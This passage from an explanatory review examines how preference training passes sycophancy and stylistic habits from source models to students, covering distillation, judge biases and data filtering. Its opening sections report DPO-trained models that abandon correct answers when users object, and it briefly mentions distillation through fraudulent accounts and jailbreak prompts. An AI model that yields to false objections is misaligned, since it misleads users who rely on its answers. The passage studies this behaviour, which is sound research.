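| … after DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 38.1% |
| … after DPO on the same pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 11.4% |
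| … after DPO on its original, judged data | 7.0% |
| … after DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 27.0% |

DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's sycophancy rate, and the pairs that Ai2 had labelled without a judge accounted for most of the increase. The study's main text gives 35% for these pairs, while its detailed results give 38.1%. Tülu 3 provides the best control. Its original preference data, which GPT-4o had scored, made it less sycophantic, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the responses with those of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

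Swapping the labels, so that the 0.6B model's responses became the chosen ones, almost eliminated the behaviour. But the model's accuracy on the full question set also fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because it often rambled and ran out of space before answering.

Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges, Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%, and the student to 38.1%. As with the bold headings, the student far exceeded the model it was learning from.

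### Predicting the student from its teachers

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 more students on responses from pairs of Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Llama 3 models, always taking both source models from one family. They tried to predict each student's rate from

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the chosen model's sycophantic agreement rate and s_R is the rejected model's. The value is zero when the two are equally sycophantic, positive when the chosen model is more so, and about 3.1 for Qwen3 32B over 0.6B. It accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

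This predictor fits the Olmo 2 results but not the Qwen3 ones. In Olmo 2, the smaller model is more sycophantic, giving in to 46.4% of challenges against 27.1% for the larger. Preferring the smaller model's responses raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it almost unchanged at 11.9%. So the student's rate can follow the teachers' habits rather than their size. Qwen3 4B and 14B have similar rates, with the 14B model slightly less sycophantic, so the formula implies that preferring its responses should reduce sycophancy a little. Instead, the student's rate rose to 24.5%, and swapping the labels cut it to 6.6%. Some other difference between the two sizes must also affect the student.

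Six training methods other than DPO that also contrast good and bad responses gave rates between 32% and 45%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave 21.3%. Models therefore picked up some of the habit by imitation, but considerably more when training also contrasted the chosen responses with rejected ones.

### Why nobody could find it in the data

These results are surprising because the chosen responses were not full of flattery and capitulation. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference data is multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and in none of them did the chosen response wrongly back down.

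A language model also rated how far each response in the whole dataset endorsed the user's opinion. About 6% of both chosen and rejected responses did so. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise from the user, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Judging by the visible text of the responses, the labels discouraged agreeing with mistaken users.

Filtering didn't work either. Blank and colleagues used a method that compares the model's internal activity on each training pair with the change that DPO produced in the model. Discarding 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but discarding 60,000 made little difference to sycophancy. Training on the 25,000 pairs that another method picked out as most sycophantic produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. The rate rose steadily with the amount of data, from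 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs to 33.0% with 100,000. The habit seems to come from differences spread across the entire dataset, each too slight to notice in a single pair.

Those differences have not been identified. Some of the objections are also instructions, such as telling the model to correct itself, so a student that has learned to follow instructions more closely might switch answers for that reason. The test may also exaggerate how much DPO changed the model overall. DPO made Olmo 3 much more likely to yield to vague objections, but the model already yielded when the objection named a particular wrong answer, 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. The study covers students of seven or eight billion parameters and one kind of conversation, so larger models may behave differently.

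### Every difference between the two models

The loss itself explains why an unwanted trait comes along with the wanted ones. Suppose that model C writes every chosen response and model R writes every rejected one. Given two responses, y₁ and y₂, the odds that y₁ is the chosen one are

(p_C(y₁) × p_R(y₂)) / (p_R(y₁) × p_C(y₂))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write y. The logarithm of these odds is r(y₁) − r(y₂), with

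r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This has exactly the form of the Bradley-Terry model, so r is the reward that fits the labels best. Blank and colleagues based their predictor on r, which measures how much more likely C is than R to write a given text, with no separate term for quality. Better arithmetic raises r only because C gets more sums right than R does, and a readiness to back down raises it only because C backs down more readily than R does.

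DPO's exact solution then multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by (p_C/p_R)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, if C is twice as likely as R to write a response, that response's probability rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, relative to a response that both are equally likely to write. Real training stops far short of this solution, but the solution shows why a student can end up more extreme than the model it learns from.

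A developer who labels the stronger model's response as preferred wants the student to learn the difference in quality. But training on these labels rewards every difference between the two models, so the student also learns differences unrelated to quality, to the extent that they help it tell the two models apart.

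## How does one company's house style spread into other models?

A company's house style can reach another developer's model by at least four routes. The developer may fine-tune on answers from the company's model, mark those answers as chosen in preference pairs, use the model as a judge, or pretrain on web pages that the model helped to write. Outside styles have probably reached most recent models by several of these routes, so a similarity between two models doesn't show which route caused it. Experiments show that fine-tuning on another model's answers is enough by itself to transfer its style. There is less evidence on what preference training adds, because few studies hold the other routes fixed.

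### Imitating another model's answers

Fine-tuning on another model's answers transfers its style much more readily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet the imitators did no better than their starting models on tests of factual knowledge and code, and sometimes did worse. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both open with an overview, list several differences and close with a summary, but the imitator's answer is wrong throughout.

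GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Any benchmark based on which answer reads better can therefore give a model a higher score for resembling a strong model, even when the imitator has learned no new facts.

Sun and colleagues measured how much imitation can change a model's style. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Both experiments changed the models' style without using preference pairs.

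Models known to share a teacher can also be hard to tell apart. In *ReasonOps* (2026), a classifier identified which of 12 models had written a piece of reasoning about 80% of the time. But it attributed 41% of the texts by a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to a Qwen model with the same teacher, and 29% of the Qwen model's texts to the Llama model.

### What developers say about copying

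Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a common and legitimate way for laboratories to make smaller versions of their own models, but accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in a letter to US senators. The letter describes 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

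In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report on the letter for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the AI company SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time of the report.

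Style only partly supports such accusations. The frontier models that Desai and colleagues tested mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, which fits Anthropic's account. But they usually mistook Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, not Claude.

Resemblance doesn't show who copied whom, because it is the same in both directions. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of their classifier's training and recorded which of the remaining models it picked for the missing model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT, which looks like copying. However, it also attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a newer Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. The classifier also has to pick one of the models it was trained on, even if none is a close match.

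### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models falsely name another company as their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most such false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model could learn to give another model's name from distillation data in which the teacher names itself, or from the many chatbot conversations people have posted on the web. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several related errors, such as giving links to another company's service, which it traces to general training data that mentions popular services. A false name doesn't imply secret copying either. Ai2's models were among those that named OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ai2 publishes its training data, which includes answers from other companies' models.

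*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) combined these slips with the similarity of models' answers to estimate how much each model had been distilled from others. Most models scored high, while Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao scored low. Base models scored higher than models with alignment training, the opposite of what one would expect if preference training were the main route. The evidence is weak because the study drew out the slips with jailbreak prompts, some of which ask the model to play a role.

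### Overused words such as "delve"

Readers noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" had become much more common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether learning from human preferences could be the cause. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct version had been trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

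| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |

The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than they appeared in the human-written abstracts.

Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, to resemble the workforce that often labels preference data. Each participant chose between abstracts of equal length, one with many of these words and one with few. After excluding careless participants, the researchers found that 52.4% of 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the words. They had removed abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious examples because many readers now dislike those words. Readers may be starting to dislike "nuanced" too, since participants chose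 the version with more of the words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

A preference this small would not explain the size of the change by itself. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, DPO's exact solution would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract over the plainer one by about 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. The comparison is rough, because the abstracts differed in many words and Meta's preference data is not public. Still, it suggests that training exaggerated the preference, as it did with bold headings, or that much of the increase had other causes.

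Supervised fine-tuning is the obvious candidate for how a house style spreads. Juzek and Ward set it aside because nobody had shown that it causes word overuse, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of DPO. Studies that test a model after each stage of training can measure the two effects separately.

### What changes at each stage of training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two model families, Olmo 2 and Zephyr, write very short stories after each training stage. They measured surprise, the average negative log-probability that a reading model gives to each token, so lower surprise means more predictable writing. For one measure, the reader was the other family's base model. The second measure was the surprise of the family's own fully trained model minus that of its base model. A lower value means that training made that kind of writing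 more predictable to the family's model.

| Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2: surprise to the other family | 1.915 | 9.2% below base | 7.0% below base |
| Zephyr: surprise to the other family | 2.105 | 24.9% below base | 24.0% below base |
| Olmo 2: surprise to its own family, trained minus base | +0.434 | −0.121 | −0.567 |
| Zephyr: surprise to its own family, trained minus base | +0.243 | −0.139 | −0.325 |

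Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the shift toward writing that is predictable to any model. DPO then moved each model family further toward its own style. Some of that second effect comes from how it was measured, because the fully trained Olmo 2 model was trained directly from the DPO version, and the fully trained Zephyr model is the DPO version.

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied models' use of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Of the 307 uses the researchers examined, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X. Among smaller open models, the construction was more common after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model in all five families. It became more common again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version, Tülu 3 and Olmo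 2.

Chosen answers in the preference data were also more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7% in Tülu 3's data and 26.5% in Olmo 2's. This is the closest match so far between a habit in the chosen answers and the same habit in the trained model. But 10 of the 12 open models used the construction less than people did, so the open data can't account for the much higher rates in commercial models. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence as observational and propose an experiment that starts from one fine-tuned model, edits only the pairs that contain the construction, and repeats the training several times.

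The strongest sign that preference training makes separate models more alike comes from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. The distance between the embeddings of Olmo 3's and Tülu 3's answers to the same prompts fell by about a third, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO. The answers also came to share more wording, but the models' use of headers and their opening and closing phrases had grown further apart by the end of training. Ai2 trained both models, so shared methods and prompts may explain some of the convergence.

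None of these studies changed only which company's model wrote the chosen answers. Blank and colleagues came closest by replacing the responses in Tülu 3's preference data, but they measured sycophancy rather than style.

### Judges that favour the manner

A model can also pick up a style from a judge that wrote none of the model's training answers. Peng and colleagues edited answers containing "not X, but Y" to put Y first or to leave out X. Three of five reward models preferred the original to the reordered version in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties, even where the construction was unnecessary, while one preferred the reordered version.

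Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also preferred the original, Claude clearly and GPT only slightly. Neither judge's preference depended on whether the context called for the construction. In one comparison, a judge called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi "slightly odd logically" but preferred it for its passion.

These tests show what judges prefer, but not what a policy learns from their choices. Geng and colleagues provide better evidence of that. Their Tülu 3 student wrote longer answers when GPT-4o picked the preferred responses than when the same responses were ranked by model size.

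Models don't necessarily favour writing like their own. Nik Khah and Bahreini also had each version of Olmo 2 and Zephyr judge stories by the other family. When the models were asked which story was better, training didn't raise any version's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so an increase of up to about five points remains possible for the most dissimilar stories. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length.

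### Shared data, shared tastes and real demand

Models may also sound alike because they were trained on the same text. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models' use of 24 style features with that of human writers, and seven of the models used "delve into" more than ten times as often as the humans did. The average excess was already large in base models. Between the base and Instruct versions, it rose from 397% to 1,087% for Llama 3.2 3B, the model that Juzek and Ward studied, but fell from 1,239% to 1,064% for Llama 3.1 8B.

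Some of that pretraining text may be machine-written, and people are adopting the same vocabulary. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found "emphasize" 5,180 times in its machine-written English texts and 16 times in its human-written ones. It also reports that news writers are using more AI-associated words. A model pretrained on recent news could therefore learn a chatbot's vocabulary without seeing any chatbot answers. Other habits may be older than chatbots. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that "not X, but Y" came partly from advertising copy and motivational posts, though this is an inference.

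The annotators may share tastes too. Juzek and Ward note that annotators tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Annotators who skim unfamiliar text may also treat these words as a sign of quality. Another theory is that "delve" is more common in the English of the countries where many annotators live, but follow-up work has not confirmed it.

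Users may simply want some of the style. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to user preference. The same study counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1's writing, 9.1 in Claude Opus 4.6's and none in Meta's Llama models', although the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5. Post-training can therefore remove a habit as well as add one, and companies that train on similar web text can produce models with very different habits.

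### Are the models growing alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as comparing time to a river when asked for a metaphor. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same prompt share a language, topic, length and chatty tone, and that this explains much of the measured similarity.

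That objection applies less to a change over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On prompts asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Patel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of distillation from that of shared data or common training methods.

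Embeddings barely track how similar people find the form of two answers, so Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures to compare open models from five families released in 2024 and 2026. The difference between families shrank by 40% in list use but grew by 85% in opening phrases and 169% in closing phrases. Each model's answers to the same prompt also became more alike on most measures. These were mostly small models whose sizes changed between releases, so the trends may not hold for the largest systems.

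A user who asks several models for ideas may therefore get less variety than the different phrasing suggests. Post-training seems to contribute to this, but its effects vary. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) found that it narrowed the themes of stories by Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, while its effect on style varied by family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same training steps reduced variety by different amounts in different versions of Olmo 3, depending on the data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) argues that the narrowing is latent in base models and that later training can only amplify it.

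As a house style spreads to other models, it blurs some source cues in preference data and leaves others intact. An answer's lists are now a weaker clue to which model family wrote it, and its opening and closing lines are a stronger one. If a weaker model has learned to imitate the stronger one, its rejected answers will look more like the chosen ones, so a reward model will benefit less from recognising the source. But a reward model that already favours Claude's style would probably also favour a model that imitates Claude, even when the imitator's answers are less accurate.

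## Does taking both responses from the same model remove the cue?

Taking both responses from one model removes the source-model cue, because a source that both responses share can't predict which one is preferred. Style cues can remain. One response can still be longer or contain more lists, and those differences will predict the label if the ranking favours them.

### How developers make same-model pairs

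A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so a developer can send it the same prompt several times and get different answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, makes unlikely words more common. A person, a judge model or a reward model then ranks the answers, and the developer pairs a high-ranked answer with a low-ranked one.

Some tasks allow a stricter ranking. The model in *Q-Reflector* (2026) gives a verdict on a computer action from screenshots taken before and after it. The researchers sampled five answers to each training example at a temperature of 0.8, then paired answers whose verdict matched a checked label with answers whose verdict didn't. An example produced no pair if its five verdicts were all right or all wrong, and 880 examples yielded only 559 pairs. The label covers only the verdict, so a chosen answer may still explain its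 verdict badly.

Developers can also vary the instructions. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) describes sampling a model that writes database queries 16 times with instructions to reason in writing first and 16 times without. If all 16 direct answers were correct, the researchers labelled a direct answer as chosen, to discourage needless reasoning. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method called RLCD, which prompts for a good answer and a bad one and so needs no judge.

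When the label depends on which prompt produced each answer, the pair still contains something like a source cue, even though both answers come from the same model. Any habit that the "good" prompt brings out, relevant or not, will tend to appear in the chosen answers. The same would happen with two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) if the later one always supplied the chosen answer. In the database example, the visible difference is what the researchers wanted to teach. Different sampling settings leave a much fainter trace, which classifiers detect little better than chance.

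### What cancels and what remains

Suppose one model answers the cast-iron pan question twice, with the same instructions and settings. The first answer is a 60-word numbered list, and the second is 20 words of plain prose. Any habit the model shows in every answer, such as offering more help at the end, cancels out of the score difference, but the list format and the extra 40 words don't.

The ranking determines whether the list becomes a cue. Curci and colleagues' formula for guessing the label from one feature needs only the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have the feature. If the model uses a list in half its answers, the ranking ignores lists, and lists are no more common in better answers, then both shares are 50% and the list doesn't help predict the label. But suppose the ranker picks the answer with a list 70% of the time when only one answer has one, which is true of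 half the pairs. Lists then appear in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, so guessing the label from the list alone is right 60% of the time. The list is still a cue, though a weaker one than in the earlier example of two source models, where the figure was 80%.

Taking the best and worst of many samples from one model can strengthen a style cue. If a ranker always puts lists first and half of all samples contain lists, the presence of a list predicts the label 75% of the time with two samples. With four, this rises to 94%, because the chosen answer lacks a list only if all four samples do. Real rankers are less extreme, but picking the pair with the widest score gap also tends to widen the gap in any feature the ranker overvalues.

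A judge can pass on biases other than length and formatting. Curci and colleagues also mention a preference for text that resembles the judge's own.

### What recent model reports describe

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built a separate set of preference pairs for each of their two models, about 155,000 for the smaller and 144,000 for the larger. gpt-oss-120b scored each model's four answers to a prompt, usually from 1 to 10 for helpfulness but from 1 to 5 for safety on safety prompts. The team paired the best answer with the worst only if the best scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points, or, on safety prompts, scored above 3 and led by at least 1.

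The team also told the judge not to penalise answers for differences in how long the model had reasoned. Their cap of 1.5 on the length ratio limits the size of the length gap but not its direction. If every chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as its rejected partner, every pair would meet the cap and length would still predict every label. The judge had also written the reasoning and most of the answers used to fine-tune both models, so it may have favoured the samples most like its own writing.

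Bilibili, a Chinese video company, chose its model's own refusals over human-written ones for the safety pairs in its *Index SLM Technical Report*, but the report gives no figures for the comparison. In its example, a request for help making a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a general apology, while the model's refusal specifies what it won't help with.

The model wrote these refusals under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told it to refuse. The chosen responses were therefore written under different instructions from the rejected ones, and a stock refusal phrase could become a cue, but refusing is also what the pairs are meant to teach. For writing tasks, Bilibili sampled responses and ranked them with its own reward model.

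### Same author, or the student's own answers?

Two responses can come from the same model without that model being the student, the model in training. LLM-jp-4 and Index SLM both used the student's answers. The safest recipe in *More is Less* did too, so its results can't show whether using a single model or using the student helped.

*DCRM* separates them better. The researchers trained students on the same 60,000 prompts with answers from the student itself, from one other model, or from two other models. A reward model chose the labels, except in the last row, where Gemma's answer was always labeled as preferred. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

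| Source of the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The student | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B only | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B only | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma over Mistral, not judged | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Taking both responses from the same model seems to matter less than the other two variables. Llama 2 gained far more from its own answers than from any other model's. For Llama 3.2, Gemma-only pairs did better than judged Gemma–Mistral pairs, but Mistral-only pairs did slightly worse. Dropping the judge caused the clearest harm. The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in their labels.

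The comparison also favours the single-model sets. There the researchers drew five samples per prompt and kept the pair with the widest gap in reward, whereas the cross-model sets had one sample from each model. In a second experiment they selected pairs from the larger pool by a different measure:

DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability gap + 1)

Edit distance counts the tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, and the log-probability gap is how much more likely the student is to generate one than the other. A high value therefore means the responses differ greatly in reward but little otherwise. With this selection, Llama 2 reached 16.8% with Gemma–Mistral pairs and 17.4% with Mistral-only pairs, while Llama 3.2 reached 24.5% and 21.7%, respectively, so taking both responses from the same model gave no consistent advantage. Llama 2 still did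 best with its own responses, at 22.4%.

Same-model pairs weren't much freer of style differences than pairs from different models. GPT-4o mini named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Features irrelevant to the task, such as writing style and tone, made up 36% of these differences in Llama 2's own pairs, 37% in Mistral's, 44% in Gemma's and 38% in the judged Gemma–Mistral pairs. These shares don't show whether the differences were consistent from pair to pair, as they would need to be to act as a cue. Some were consistent in the unjudged data, where Gemma's answers had more emojis, for example, and the trained model's output reflected such differences.

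### Effects on reward-model accuracy

Pace and colleagues measured the effect of adding same-model pairs to a reward model's training data. They trained a first reward model on half of a human-labelled dataset, then used a fine-tuned language model to generate 64 answers to each remaining prompt. They used the first reward model to pick the best and worst answers to each prompt, and trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of the human pairs and these automatic ones. Its accuracy on held-out human preferences rose by up to about 2.3%. Earlier work had estimated that doubling the training data raises accuracy by about 1%.

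This shows that same-model pairs can improve a reward model, but not that they do so because both responses come from the same model. The new pairs also came from the model that would later become the policy, and they were the extremes of 64 samples. The method beat RLCD, in which one model writes both answers under contrasting prompts, so using the same model for both answers was not enough on its own to match it.

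Pace and colleagues also prove that if the first reward model's predicted probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, then with enough samples the chosen answer is truly the preferred one with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, that is at least 80%. The guarantee weakens if the first reward model strongly favors lists, because its error is then large on pairs where only one answer has a list.

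A reward model can still learn things other than quality when the source cue is removed. Reward models trained on Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses, still appear to have memorised something about how the data was collected.

### When the answers are too alike

Two answers from one model often differ little in quality, which makes it hard to judge which is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by treating each annotator's judgment as the true quality plus a personal bias. Under this formula, an annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time when the quality gap is 2.0, but only 55% of the time, which is close to chance, when the gap is 0.2.

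Training results show the same drawback. When *DCRM* left the reward gap out of its measure, the measure selected pairs that were merely similar, and Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, only slightly above its win rate before training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted answers by how far their reward lay from the average. Pairing answers two standard deviations above the average with answers two below it worked best in most cases, better than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing answers two above with answers one above did much worse, though the student was still no worse than before training.

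A wide gap in reward helps only if the reward model ranks the responses correctly. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested reward models on mathematics and found one that scored an incorrect solution above the correct one in more than 12% of cases. The reward model the researchers adopted made this mistake on 2.76% of 4,919 problems from a different set.

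Taking both responses from one model also excludes any answer that the model never writes. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) discarded every training question that its model failed in all eight attempts, because there was no correct answer to label as chosen. These are the questions on which a stronger model's answer would help most. DPO on the remaining questions raised the model's success rate on a single attempt by 4.8%, but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts by 11%. The model became more reliable on what it could already do, but less likely to find a solution by trying something different.

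### Getting variety from one model

Raising the temperature to get more varied answers from one model changes their wording more reliably than their substance. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, tested 21 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that the range of values in the answers didn't rise steadily with temperature.

The proposed solution of asking for all four answers in one request works better because each answer depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repeating itself. It raised the share of sets with at least one answer expressing survival values, which put economic and physical security first, from 30% to 53%.

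They then tested whether the variety helped in training. They took the prompts from PRISM, the dataset with 21 source models, and had GPT-4o label which answer better matched a target value, such as traditional or secular values. Models fine-tuned on one Llama model's ordinary samples, or on PRISM's original answers, beat the same models without fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model won about 70% to 90% of the time. One model prompted for variety therefore supplied more useful contrast than PRISM's 21 models. GPT-4o both chose the labels and scored the results. The test measured how well models learned a specified value, so it gives little evidence about whether a reward model would judge general quality more accurately.

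Community Alignment doesn't use the method for every answer. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three answers that the model wrote together and a fourth that it wrote without the special instruction. If people tended to prefer one kind of answer, any stylistic difference between the two kinds could become a cue, even though the same model wrote both.

Sun, Shen and Ton instead propose widening the gap by comparing answers to different prompts. A good answer to one question and a poor answer to another may be easier to rank than two middling answers to the same question, and both can still come from one model. This suits a separate reward model, which scores each answer separately. It doesn't carry over directly to DPO, because the prompt-dependent term in DPO's implicit reward cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt.

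## Can the cue be matched, rewritten or trained away?

Matching, rewriting and extra training can all weaken a style cue in mixed data, but they also lose some pairs, content or accuracy. Researchers know much less about source cues, because nearly all the tests concern length, formatting or features they planted.

### Matching and filtering

Style-controlled sampling drops pairs until a style cue no longer predicts the label. Matching keeps only pairs whose two responses agree on the cue. Balancing also keeps some pairs that disagree, selected so that the cue appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses.

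Take the earlier example in which the model that writes every chosen response uses bold text 80% of the time and the other model uses it 20% of the time. If they use it independently, 1,000 pairs divide up as follows:

| Which response has bold text | Pairs | Left after matching | Left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 640 | 0 | 40 |
| Only the rejected one | 40 | 0 | 40 |
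| Both or neither | 320 | 320 | 320 |

Guessing the label from bold text is right 80% of the time before sampling and 50% of the time after either matching or balancing. Matching discards 68% of the data, and balancing discards 60%.

The two methods also affect the reward model differently. In a matched pair, bold text cancels out of the score difference, so the pair can't correct a preference for bold text that the starting model already has. Balanced pairs can correct it because the preference raises their loss. If bold text adds 1.0 to a score and nothing else separates the responses, the average loss on the 80 pairs that differ in bold text is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if bold text adds nothing.

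Length is easier to balance. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, so balancing length alone would discard only 12% to 26% of the pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) finds pairs in Arena votes where style and human preference conflict, without rewriting any text, but uses them for testing instead of training.

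Balancing a source cue can require discarding far more data. When Argilla had GPT-4 Turbo rate the Orca pairs, the GPT answer won about 6,900 and lost about 2,000, so a balanced set would keep only about 4,000 of those 8,900 pairs. The GPT answer never loses under Intel's original labels, so no balanced set exists.

Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 filtered the preference data for Olmo 3 by length. Before filtering, the two answers differed by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs and by more than 564 tokens in a fifth of the unjudged ones. Filtering made the model's answers shorter and lowered its scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and MATH. The team accepted the lower scores because its informal in-house tests almost uniformly favoured the shorter, more direct model. Those tests are weak evidence about users in general, but they fit Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding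 that people usually reject padded answers.

Filtering can also lower accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted a formatting bias in 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs by adding a few pairs that favoured bold text (0.7%) or lists (1.4%) for no good reason. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering the data only partly reduced these preferences and substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

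Matching also leaves every unmatched cue in place. This may be why equal lengths and stripped formatting didn't make the students in *More is Less* safer. A reward model may also rely more on the remaining cues, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

### Rewriting the responses

A developer can keep the pairs and have one model rewrite both responses in a common style. The rewriter's own habits then appear in both responses and mostly cancel out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this on language models acting as judges, which sometimes favour their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of both competing models in the same humorous style. The study's self-preference score fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

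The remaining preference may come from content, as the study suggests, or from traces of the original wording. Paraphrasing barely reduced the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' source classifier, so a reward model trained on paraphrases could probably still detect the source. Summarising reduced accuracy more, but it also discards much of what makes one answer better than another.

For example, to make the two cast-iron pan answers equally long, a rewriter must either cut advice from the 80-word answer or invent some for the 13-word one. In both cases the label no longer describes the texts, and the developer needs a new judgment of which is better.

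Editing a single feature loses less. Bharadwaj and colleagues add training pairs in which one response has more of an unwanted feature, such as padding or jargon, and label that response as rejected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes how to find the features first. A separate model proposes explanations for the target reward model's choices, and the researchers keep those that seem unrelated to quality. They then leave each chosen response unchanged and minimally rewrite the rejected one to include the feature.

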